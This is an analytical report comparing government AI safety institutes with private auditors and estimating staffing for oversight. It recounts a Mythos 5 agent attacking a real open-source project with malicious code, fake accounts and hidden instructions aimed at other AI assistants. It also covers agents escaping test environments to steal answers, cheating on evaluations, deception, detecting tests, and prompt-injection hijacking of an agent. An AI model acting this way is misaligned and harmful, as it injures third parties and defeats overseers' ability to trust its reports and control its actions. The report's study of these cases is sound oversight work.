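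But an institution can survive and still change its purpose. The halt to CAISSI's publications in June did not require anyone to leave. Budd (2026) and Khanna could write letters about it, but they could not cite a statute that obliged the centre to publish. Khanna also cites reporting that the centre had removed documents about its testing agreements, so outsiders lost some of the record. The President and the Commerce Department assign most of the centre's tasks and can withdraw them in the same way until Congress gives the centre a basis in law, as H.R. 9363 would. UK AISI has no statutory basis either, and a prime minister with other priorities could shrink it or merge it into another body.

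Only the AI Office has a lasting legal mandate. The EU AI Act obliges developers to manage their models' risks whoever runs the office, and changing that requires the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states. But most of the office's technology specialists are contract agents with a six-year limit, so those who joined in 2024 will have to leave those posts by 2030.

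## The technical work of government teams and private auditors compared

Lower pay, slow hiring and short stays suggest that government staff are less skilled than the engineers at private auditors. UK AISI, its American counterpart and several private auditors have published enough work to test this. The AI Office, which gained the power to test models only months ago, has little public record so far.

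The most direct evidence of a team's technical depth is its discovery of a fault that the developer had missed or kept to itself. Such discoveries rarely become public, so other signs are useful too. A skilled team should make original findings and design tests whose results are not misleading. It should also work fast, since it may get a new model only a few weeks before release. Whether the team's work affects a release is a less reliable sign, because that depends on its authority as well as its skill.

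### Faults that developers had missed

Developers release each major model with a document, often called a system card, that describes the model's abilities, risks and testing. In July 2026, Transformer pointed out that OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both listed several vulnerabilities that UK AISI had found, but none that CAISI had found.

This is strong evidence of UK AISI's technical competence. Developers' own staff normally attack a model's safeguards before outsiders do, so the institute was finding holes that remained after internal testing. The companies had little reason to exaggerate how many holes an outsider found in their products, though they may like to show that they invited a tough tester. The institute's own publications are consistent with this evidence. In February 2026 it released Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that,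 according to AISI, produces universal jailbreaks (single tricks that work on most forbidden questions) even against the best-defended systems.

CAISI's absence from the same documents is much weaker evidence about its skill, and one case shows its technical depth as clearly as anything in the British record. In September 2025 OpenAI credited the centre with finding two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer. CAISI's engineers combined these flaws with a technique that hijacks the agent through text it reads, and could then take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

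Chance and team size could also explain much of the difference. Suppose the 2026 documents credited UK AISI with six vulnerabilities. An equally skilled team a third as large would find two on average, and would find none about 13 per cent of the time (e⁻²) if finds were independent. In practice, one good attack often leads to several finds, which makes finding none even more likely.

Private auditors have found faults of a different kind. In 2025 Apollo Research tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and found it so prone to deception that Apollo advised the company not to release it, even internally. Anthropic judged that it had largely fixed the problem in the later version it released. METR reported in October 2026 that it had found gaps in how OpenAI monitors its own AI agents, and OpenAI has since extended that monitoring.

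Judging by the faults each has found that developers missed, UK AISI looks at least as good as the private auditors at breaking safeguards. Apollo and METR have stronger records on deception and on companies' internal controls, but they specialise in these subjects.

### A test with no planted way in

UK AISI's most ambitious published test is Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AI agents try to break into. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure. The institute built it with SpecterOps, an American security company, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design.

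Earlier ranges, or simulated networks, contained weaknesses that designers had planted in a sequence for the model to find. That makes scoring easy, but a model that can follow a planted sequence may fail on a network without one. Zero Energy has no planted sequence, and its network has three separately managed parts, for corporate, administrative and research computers, with encrypted or signed internal traffic and software that looks for attacks on individual machines. An agent starts on a computer with hacking tools and a network connection but no password. It succeeds if it recovers the scrambled password of the chief administrator account in the research part, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026).

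| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

With twelve successes in twelve runs, we can be 95 per cent confident that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network is above about 78 per cent (0.05^(1/12)). By comparison, AISI found in April that Claude Mythos Preview completed an easier 32-step range in only three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had completed it. The agents in Zero Energy also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its previous ranges.

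The test had a serious flaw. A misconfigured router let agents make their connections look as if they came from inside the network. They could then reach protected services and the computers that control logins without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. This gave them a better starting position than the designers intended, so the success rates do not measure how often they would have got in from outside.

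The error probably does not explain the difference between the models, because GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the same network and failed every time. UK AISI also disclosed the error, along with other limits that make the result less alarming. The agents ran without safeguards and faced no human defenders, and the builders had switched off one Windows protection because it did not work well in the simulation. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the results do not reflect how the models perform in public use, where safeguards are on. The design was sound and the reporting was candid, but the builders made a mistake that five months of work and an expert review of the architecture did not catch.

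Irregular, a private security start-up that announced $80 million of investment in 2025, tested two of the same models in a different way. Its FrontierCyber tests measure whether a model can find previously unknown flaws in real software and hardware, and its CyScenarioBench measures whether a model can carry out a complete attack, from planning to recovery after setbacks. The figures below are success rates from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

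| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

These results show a large improvement, whereas Zero Energy shows a jump from complete failure to complete success because it is a single network with one goal and gives no credit for partial progress. Tasks at several difficulty levels measure progress more finely. But Irregular's private test has design problems too. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on its Hard challenges than on its Easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Either the levels do not match what models find difficult, or each level has too few challenges to give a reliable success rate.

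The two sets of results are more useful together. OpenAI says a model reaches its "Critical" level for hacking if it can either create working attacks on previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. GPT-6 Astra solved no Elite challenge in Irregular's tests, which bear mostly on the first condition, but it succeeded every time on Zero Energy, which bears on the second. An official who had seen only the private results might have doubted a Critical rating that the British results support.

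### The test that reached a real software project

In July 2026 a UK AISI hacking test led to the kind of incident such tests are meant to prevent. The institute had given AI agents internet access, to match the tools a human attacker would have, and had switched off the developers' filters for hacking requests. On 28 July its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from.

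Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that the institute then reviewed 122 runs of the same hacking challenge. In ten of them, an agent had taken unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five.

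In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It created several fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code, and tried to trick other people's AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. The maintainer did not accept the code, and the institute has found no evidence of real-world harm.

#### Weak containment

UK AISI acknowledged that its design choices had partly enabled the behaviour, though its earlier work should have made it unusually well placed to avoid them. AISI says that in March it published a benchmark that tests whether agents can escape from their test environments. In April it reported that an agent inside one of its sandboxes had worked out the institute's name and a staff member's identity, despite countermeasures. Three weeks before the July incident, its engineers described using AI models to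 search their research platform for configuration errors.

So the institute had people who understood containment, but it seems not to have turned that understanding into rules for every test, such as which websites an agent may reach and who watches while it runs. Hiring better researchers would not fix this, because it is more a management problem than a shortage of talent.

AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests and promised tighter control of internet access, live monitoring and a review of how it designs tests. Around 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made these changes with help from the NCSC and could resume most testing. Anthropic and OpenAI released several new models during the pause, which lasted about eight weeks.

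Private organisations have made similar mistakes. Alspach (2026) notes in *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed before August that models had broken out of their hacking tests. Developers pay far more than UK AISI and know their own models better, so the incident is poor evidence that public staff are especially careless. But a government body has more to lose from such mistakes, because it depends on developers trusting it with models whose safeguards are off.

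#### Skilled investigation

The institute's later investigation is among the best public evidence of its staff's ability. Mythos 5 had claimed that the people it attacked were simulated characters. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the model attacked them because it mistakenly believed this.

When a model's record of its own work grows too long, software replaces the record with a summary, and the model continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They made as many as 16 such additions, then let the model continue in a simulation without internet access. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would harm anyone.

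If Mythos 5 had simply been mistaken, better evidence should have stopped it. After an average of about four additions, it usually said, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and fell outside the task. Yet it still attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 runs. Because the sample is small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 per cent. The researchers acknowledge that an instruction in a summary may influence the model less than one from the user.

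The model's answers about what it would do did not predict its behaviour. This was an original finding, and it suggests that assessing a model's conduct by asking it could mislead any supervisor. Six of the seven models in the experiment showed some version of this gap between answers and behaviour. The researchers then built 100 simulated scenarios and ran eight recent models through them to see whether the behaviour extended beyond a single transcript.

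They also left GPT-6 Astra out of the first experiment because it recognised the simulation too often for its results to mean much. Careless testers would have included it and reported good behaviour. Apollo and OpenAI had the same problem in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). Anti-scheming training reduced the share of tests in which OpenAI's o3 acted covertly, from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent, but it also made the model more likely to notice it was being tested, which may explain part of the fall. The best public and private teams seem to be at about the same level on this problem.

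Anthropic ran its own analysis and agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models. But the company and UK AISI disagree about why newer models did better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). One explanation is improved training. Another is that the model detected a possible test, which Järviniemi and colleagues think may partly explain the results for Claude Opus 5.5. If they are right, some of the apparent improvement would disappear in ordinary use. A supervisor needs staff who can argue this with a developer on equal terms, and UK AISI had them in this case.

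### Original findings and speed

METR produced one of the quickest outside analyses of 2026. On 22 November OpenAI published figures on its models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text. Within days METR calculated, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), that loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as from 2022 to 2025. Based on standard formulas relating loss to computing power, one would have expected the decline to slow.

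That matters to governments because a supervisor who plans for steady progress will prepare the wrong tests. But METR worked from numbers that OpenAI chose to release, measured on OpenAI's own code. The analysis shows skill with data and good judgment about what is important, but it could not establish whether the figures were right. A public body with the power to demand documents could check the figures if it employed someone who knew to request the records behind them.

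UK AISI had found a similar acceleration in hacking by running its own tests. It estimates the length of task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. METR introduced this kind of measure, called a "time horizon", in 2025. UK AISI estimated in November 2025 that the time horizon for hacking tasks was doubling every eight months, then revised this to 4.7 months in February 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At the first rate the horizon would grow about 2.8-fold a year, and at the second about 5.9-fold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend.

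Some of UK AISI's findings cast doubt on its earlier results. In July, AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its hacking evaluations. It has also shown that raising the limit on an agent's computing power changes the agent's score and can alter how fast the field appears to be progressing. AISI's main product is test scores, so it takes a risk by publishing these findings, and its willingness to do so makes its other results more believable.

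CAISI's published evaluations from 2026 include one of DeepSeek V4 Pro. In an earlier study, from September 2025, the centre compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

This measurement is competent and useful, but it is weaker evidence of technical depth because anyone with enough computers can download the same models and repeat the tests. UK AISI has run similar tests and found that DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months before them, a narrower gap than the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025. The two governments' joint assessment of Kimi K3 found that the model trailed the leading American closed models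 at hacking. UK AISI would have had little reason to share that work with a partner it thought incompetent.

Both public and private teams can work quickly when they already have the tools. UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, days before its launch, and disclosed the July incident a week after noticing it. Building new tests is much slower. The Zero Energy test took five months, and if five engineers on the institute's top pay package had worked on it throughout, their time would have cost about £350,000. The first strong models to try it solved it every time. Constantin reports that Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that his team had expected the test to last much longer. It can no longer show which of two strong models is more likely to break in, though evaluators can still use it to compare the speed and cost of successful attacks.

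### Whether the findings changed a release

Few outside findings have visibly changed a release. The clearest case is Apollo's 2025 advice against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4, though Anthropic might have found and fixed the problem without Apollo.

UK AISI's fixes are smaller and more frequent. When a developer's documents list a vulnerability that the institute found, the developer has usually had a chance to repair it, so the released model is safer in that respect. Zero Energy does not seem to have had a larger effect. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical when it launched the model in November, two weeks before UK AISI published results that supported the rating. The institute may have shared its findings with OpenAI before the launch, but OpenAI had said months earlier that it could not rule out the Critical level for an Astra model.

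CAISI had even less influence when the Commerce Department used export controls to take Mythos and Fable offline. The centre seems to have tested the model days before, and its director was reportedly briefed on what it could do. Transformer concludes that the centre's evaluations had little effect on the outcome, which senior political figures and business leaders fought over. Even excellent scientific advice from the centre would probably not have changed the result.

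### When developers withhold a model

Access to models has shaped these track records almost as much as skill has. In early September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to UK AISI. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) describes this as the first time the company had bypassed the institute. UK AISI's riskiest hacking tests were paused at the time, which may have made it easier for Anthropic to go ahead without them.

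On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House had reportedly asked both companies to keep the models from Britain until American authorities had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), citing Politico, reports that the request came from the national cyber director's office. A senior official justified it by saying that the developers were American companies. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story in the Deccan Chronicle, gives a more practical reason, which is that Washington wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners saw the models.

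The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), though the White House and the companies did not immediately comment. UK AISI had pre-release access to OpenAI's models again by 10 November, when it began testing GPT-6.2 Astra.

It is less clear whether Anthropic has gone back to sharing models before release. For the investigation that UK AISI published in October, researchers used Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 with the hacking filters off and could read their full written reasoning, which is access that ordinary customers do not get. But both models were already on sale, and the first Zero Energy results cover only OpenAI's models. UK AISI says it expects to test other developers' models in future. Anthropic may therefore be cooperating closely, but only after release.

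The institute's engineers were no less skilled in September than in August. But if they were judged only by the models they tested before release, a decision in Washington would have made their performance appear to collapse and then recover within two months.

Access again mattered more than ability in the case of Mythos. The AI Office struggled to get access to the model, while CAISI already had it in April, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*, and so did UK AISI. Since August the EU has been able to require a developer to let it evaluate a model, so refusing is now riskier. The Commission had still not opened a formal case by early December. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to investigate both Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, over agents that had escaped from test environments. An investigation could bring access, but probably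 too late to affect models that have been on sale for months.

Private auditors also need a developer's permission to do their work. OpenAI allowed Irregular to assess GPT-6 Astra and METR to examine its internal monitoring. If a company refuses an auditor, the public may never learn of it.

### Hidden work and shared staff

Published records are a biased sample of what these teams do. The halt on publication has hidden some of the American centre's work since June, and confidentiality agreements hide part of the private auditors' work. Developers also decide which of the outsiders' findings to mention in their documents, and may leave out the most embarrassing ones.

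Successes are easier to publish than failures, so a team that spends two weeks attacking a safeguard without breaking it will seldom write a long article about the attempt, even though it has learned something useful. The published work therefore shows what each team can do at its best but gives little evidence of how often it misses a serious fault. Measuring that would require planting known faults in a model and seeing which teams found them. UK AISI ran an exercise of this type in 2025, when it hid deliberately underperforming models among honest ones and compared ten ways of detecting them. Nobody has published a similar contest between public and private teams.

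The teams are also hard to compare because they differ in size. UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff, while METR and Apollo each had a few dozen people in 2025. UK AISI's longer list of publications therefore does not show that its average engineer is better than METR's. For a supervisor, the team's total ability matters more, and a large team can cover hacking, biology and deception at once. The American centre, with perhaps 30 technical staff, is closer in size to the private auditors.

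Many of the same people have also worked in both government teams and private auditors. METR began inside the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded before he joined the American government's testing centre. UK AISI has worked with Irregular on how much computing power is needed for hacking tests, and has given METR the transcripts from the July incident for an independent review. When staff move between these organisations and check each other's work, any difference in skill between public and private teams could disappear or reverse within a year or two.

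## How many public experts are needed to check private auditors

Private auditors seem to be about as skilled as government teams, so a government short of engineers could leave most of the testing to them. Someone in government would still have to judge whether the auditors had tested well. Several current proposals divide the work this way.

### Who would do what

Under the draft Great American AI Act of June 2026, CAISI would license "independent verification organisations", and every large developer would have to hire one. These auditors would assess a developer twice a year and whenever the centre's director asked, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The scheme would lapse after three years. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, the centre could charge auditors and developers fees on top of its $100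 million a year, which would make it less dependent on annual votes in Congress. But Transformer points out that a developer would not have to follow its auditor's recommendations.

In July the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill based on this part of the draft (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). It would put a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, instead of CAISI, in charge of licensing. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026), only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a licensed auditor. The fees in this version would cover only the cost of registering developers, so Congress would have to find other money for the engineers who judge the auditors.

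The bill went to two House committees on 23 July and had gone no further by early September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). OpenAI has endorsed it (CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

Some states are ahead of Congress. Illinois requires third-party audits, while California's current law mostly makes developers disclose how they manage risks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies, which hold much of the expertise, to design their own safeguards while public bodies check their claims. In August, California's legislature passed a bill that would have a state agency certify independent testers by January 2028 (Stan, 2026, *California is deciding who may verify AI*).

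The EU gives the public body more control over who does the testing, because the AI Office appoints outside experts itself, whereas an American developer would choose among licensed firms. In the EU, a developer that refuses access for an evaluation risks a fine. However, Christoph considers the pool of qualified outside evaluators even thinner than the office's own staff. The Next Web reports that before the office's powers took effect, its outside evaluators struggled to get access to some models.

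Trahan's office argues in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that private auditors are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". They can hire faster and pay more, but an auditor chosen by the developer could also have an incentive to quickly find reasons to approve a model. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund evaluators, which could weaken that incentive, but the body would still need staff who can tell good evaluators from bad ones.

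### The jobs a government has to keep

Someone has to decide which risks each audit covers, how much computing power the tester uses and how hard the tester tries to break the safeguards. An auditor paid by the developer has little reason to suggest a test that its client might fail. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), auditors would propose their own methods, and the Under Secretary would have to find every element of the plan adequate before granting a licence. Judging the plan requires engineers and scientists who have run such tests themselves.

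Licensing also needs lawyers and accountants to trace an auditor's funding and check whether its staff own shares in a developer, but it takes engineers to tell whether the auditor's methods still work on the newest models. The bill would require the Under Secretary to revoke a licence once technology had made an auditor's methods obsolete, so engineers would have to keep reviewing auditors after they were licensed. Panels of outside experts could advise on licences, which would reduce the number of permanent posts needed.

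The threat of losing a licence would matter more than usual because the bill protects auditors from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they assessed. An accounting firm that approves false accounts risks being sued by investors, but an AI auditor would mainly have to worry about the Under Secretary's staff, and would worry less if those staff could not recognise poor work.

A government can have tests repeated without running any itself, since the Under Secretary could order another assessment to reproduce a finding. But if two auditors disagreed, an official would have to work out which was right, and would probably need to rerun part of the test to do so.

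Weak reports are hard to spot even when the auditor is honest. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to. An auditor could follow its approved plan and still measure the wrong thing. A lawyer can check that the report discloses limits on access and carries the right signatures, but an engineer has to read the transcripts to see whether the model failed because it lacked the skill or because the question was faulty. IFP says this can mean reading hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning.

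Disputes need technical staff as well as case managers and lawyers. The bill would give a developer 14 days to answer an auditor's recommendations, and the auditor another seven to say whether the answer was good enough. A case manager can keep to that timetable, but judging whether a promised fix would work takes engineering knowledge. In disputes over what a developer may black out in the published report, a lawyer knows the rules on trade secrets but may not know whether a paragraph would help someone get round a safeguard.

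Deciding what to do is mostly a job for senior officials and lawyers, working with engineers. An auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend the model. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90. The developer could demand a rapid hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. A government that relied entirely on the auditor's word would be in a weak position at that hearing, particularly if the developer brought its own engineers.

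### A staffing estimate

The number of technical staff needed depends mainly on how many models need testing and how long each test takes. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) names four developers whose models the June draft would subject to audits: OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Adding Meta makes five. Suppose each has four major releases a year, a full evaluation takes 60 person-weeks (15 people for four weeks), and each employee has 40 working weeks a year after holidays and training.

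A government that ran every test would also have to build the tests. The estimate includes 600 person-weeks a year for this, enough for about six tests the size of UK AISI's Zero Energy if each took five engineers five months. A government that repeated only a tenth of the work would still want some tests of its own, because rerunning an auditor's faulty test would reproduce the fault, and the estimate includes 200 person-weeks to build them. It also includes four person-weeks to read each audit report and ten to license or review each of six auditors.

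| Task | Person-weeks if the government runs every test | Person-weeks if it repeats a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Running evaluations | 1,200 | 120 |
| Building and updating tests | 600 | 200 |
| Reading audit reports | – | 80 |
| Licensing and reviewing auditors | – | 60 |
| Disputes, incidents and urgent decisions | 100 | 100 |
| **Total** | **1,900** | **560** |
| **Technical staff needed** | **about 48** | **14** |

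Handing 90 per cent of the testing to private auditors cuts the technical staff by only about 70 per cent, because the rest of the work shrinks more slowly and the auditors create some new work.

These assumptions are rough. At IFP's rate of $350,000 per person, its budget for running tests and monitoring the field would pay for about 39 people, compared with 30 here. Its budget for developing tests and standards would pay for about 70, compared with 15 here. IFP includes standards and a wider range of subjects, but the estimate of 48 still seems more likely to be too low than too high.

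| Changed assumption | Staff if the government runs every test | Staff if it repeats a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 14 |
| 20 person-weeks per evaluation | 28 | 12 |
| 200 person-weeks per evaluation | 118 | 21 |
| Ten developers | 78 | 19 |
| As much test-building as a government that runs every test | 48 | 24 |

If a government does all the testing itself, the number of experts it needs depends most on how long an evaluation takes, because nobody agrees on what a full evaluation includes. It could mean a few days of running existing tests or several months of trying to break a model. If the government mostly checks auditors, the number depends more on how much test-building it does. It could manage with nine people if it used the auditors' tests instead of building its own, but it would be much worse at noticing bad tests.

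The number of experts needed also depends on the share of audits repeated. Repeating half of them would take 26 people. Repeating a tenth of 20 audits means only two a year, and if three of the 20 were seriously flawed, two chosen at random would include at least one flawed audit only 28 per cent of the time. Repeating a few tests from every audit would be better. If an audit had 30 tests and ten were faulty, repeating three at random would turn up at least one faulty test 72 per cent of the time. This would take somewhat more work, since the team would have to get access to every model and set it up.

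A team of 14 is close to the smallest that could do the job. The work covers at least five specialities: hacking, biology and chemistry, safeguards, deceptive behaviour, and developers' internal monitoring. Each needs two specialists so that one resignation does not leave a gap, which makes the minimum ten however light the workload. At bank regulators' later attrition rate, a team of 14 would lose about two people a year.

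The team would also need perhaps ten lawyers, managers and support staff. At IFP's figure of $454,000 for the full cost of each employee, 24 people would cost about $10.9 million a year, slightly more than CAISI's 2026 appropriation. H.R. 9363 would exempt 15 experts from normal pay rules, enough to cover all 14 technical staff. A government could therefore pay a small checking team well above the usual cap at little cost. CAISI probably has more than 14 technical staff already, but they have many other tasks.

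### What happened when the FAA delegated to Boeing

American aviation is a good test of the claim that a few public experts can oversee many private ones. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft as safe, lets approved employees of manufacturers do much of this work. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a flight-control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading.

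The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 47 staff, of whom 25 were engineers or technical project managers, according to The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight*. About 1,500 Boeing employees did certification work for the FAA, or 60 for each of those 25. If the 25 had only rechecked that work, and had worked as fast as the Boeing employees, they could have covered less than 2 per cent of it. Rechecking a tenth of that work at the same pace would have taken 150 people.

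Staff numbers were only part of the problem. The Department of Transportation inspector general's 2021 review, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS, according to AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*. Late in development, Boeing had given the system more power to move the tail, and some of the FAA's certification engineers did not know this. More staff might have caught the change, but only if they had known to ask about it.

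The inspector general also found that the arrangement did not give Boeing's delegated staff enough independence from the company. It was unclear whether the FAA could identify future high-risk problems at Boeing, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. A later expert panel found that some of these employees were unsure of their mandate and feared retaliation for speaking up (AVweb's *Report Raps Boeing Internal Safety Oversight*).

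The FAA was also slow to act on what its staff had learned. According to The Columbian, managers were still reviewing the agency's report on the first crash when the second aircraft crashed, and they then dropped the report as "overtaken by events". An AI supervisor with excellent engineers could fail in the same way if its managers took months to approve the engineers' findings.

Even after the reforms that followed, the FAA's oversight of Boeing had serious gaps. A panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, and the inspector general later judged the FAA's oversight of Boeing's production lines "not effective" and made 16 recommendations, according to Flying's *DOT Audit*. The review covered aircraft production rather than design certification, but it suggests that a regulator that has relied heavily on a company finds it hard to rebuild its own skills.

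Supervising AI audits could be easier than the FAA's job in two respects. Fourteen public specialists would check the work of about 30 private testers, a much better ratio than the FAA had. The licensed auditors would also work for firms separate from the developer, so the developer could not block their promotions, though it could hire a different auditor next time.

Checking AI auditors would be harder in other respects. The FAA had decades of agreed standards, including limits on how often a dangerous failure may occur, while AI auditors are still working out what to measure. Boeing spent years developing the MAX, but an AI developer may change a model's safeguards a week after an audit. The FAA could also refuse to certify an aircraft, while the American testing centre has no similar power over a model. Each audit of an AI model would therefore need more expert judgement than a ratio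 based on aviation suggests.

### Using AI to check AI

AI tools could reduce the number of people needed to run tests and read transcripts, and an investigation in 2026 shows how much. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to their test. OpenAI then let METR investigate. Two METR employees and a colleague from the non-profit Redwood Research spent a total of six days working at OpenAI's offices, according to a post reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

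That is at most 18 person-days on site, very little time to investigate a hack in which many agents had coordinated over several days. Stan reports that the investigators also used about $400,000 of computing credits for help from AI, which OpenAI provided free. At list prices, that is roughly eleven times the cost of the investigators' time on site, which would be about $36,000 at IFP's cost per employee. A government that paid for its own credits could therefore save on staff and still spend more overall. IFP's allowance for computing at a "limited" centre, about $1.8 million a year, would cover four such inquiries.

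AI tools would also save few staff on a team that mostly checks auditors. If the tools halved the time needed to run evaluations and read reports, a government that ran every test would need about 33 technical staff instead of 48, while one that repeated a tenth of the tests would need 12 instead of 14. To shrink the smaller team much further, the tools would have to help build tests and judge auditors, and the team would still want two people in each speciality.

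The bigger difficulty is whose AI the government would use. METR's investigators relied on a model from the same family as the agents they were investigating, and such a model may have the same blind spots. Two reviewers that each miss one fault in five will together miss only one in 25 if their misses are independent, but still one in five if they miss the same faults. A model might also judge a related model too leniently, and its written answers may not show this.

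Relying on a company's model also gives the company some control over the investigation. It could withdraw free credits, or learn from the supervisor's queries what the supervisor suspected. Installing the model on government computers would keep the company from seeing those queries, but the company would have to agree.

A supervisor could use a rival developer's model instead, but the government probably supervises that developer too, and the rival has a commercial interest in its competitor's faults. Models with freely downloadable weights don't have to run on a developer's servers, but the best of them are Chinese and some months behind the leading models, and an American agency would hesitate to trust one with this work. Using two models from different companies and comparing their answers seems the most practical choice for now.

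The team could also plant known faults in transcripts and count how many each model finds. If a model found 45 of 50, the staff would know roughly how well it detected faults of that type. But only someone who understood how models fail could plant realistic faults, and they would need new examples whenever a developer released a new model. This would use up some of the time AI had saved.
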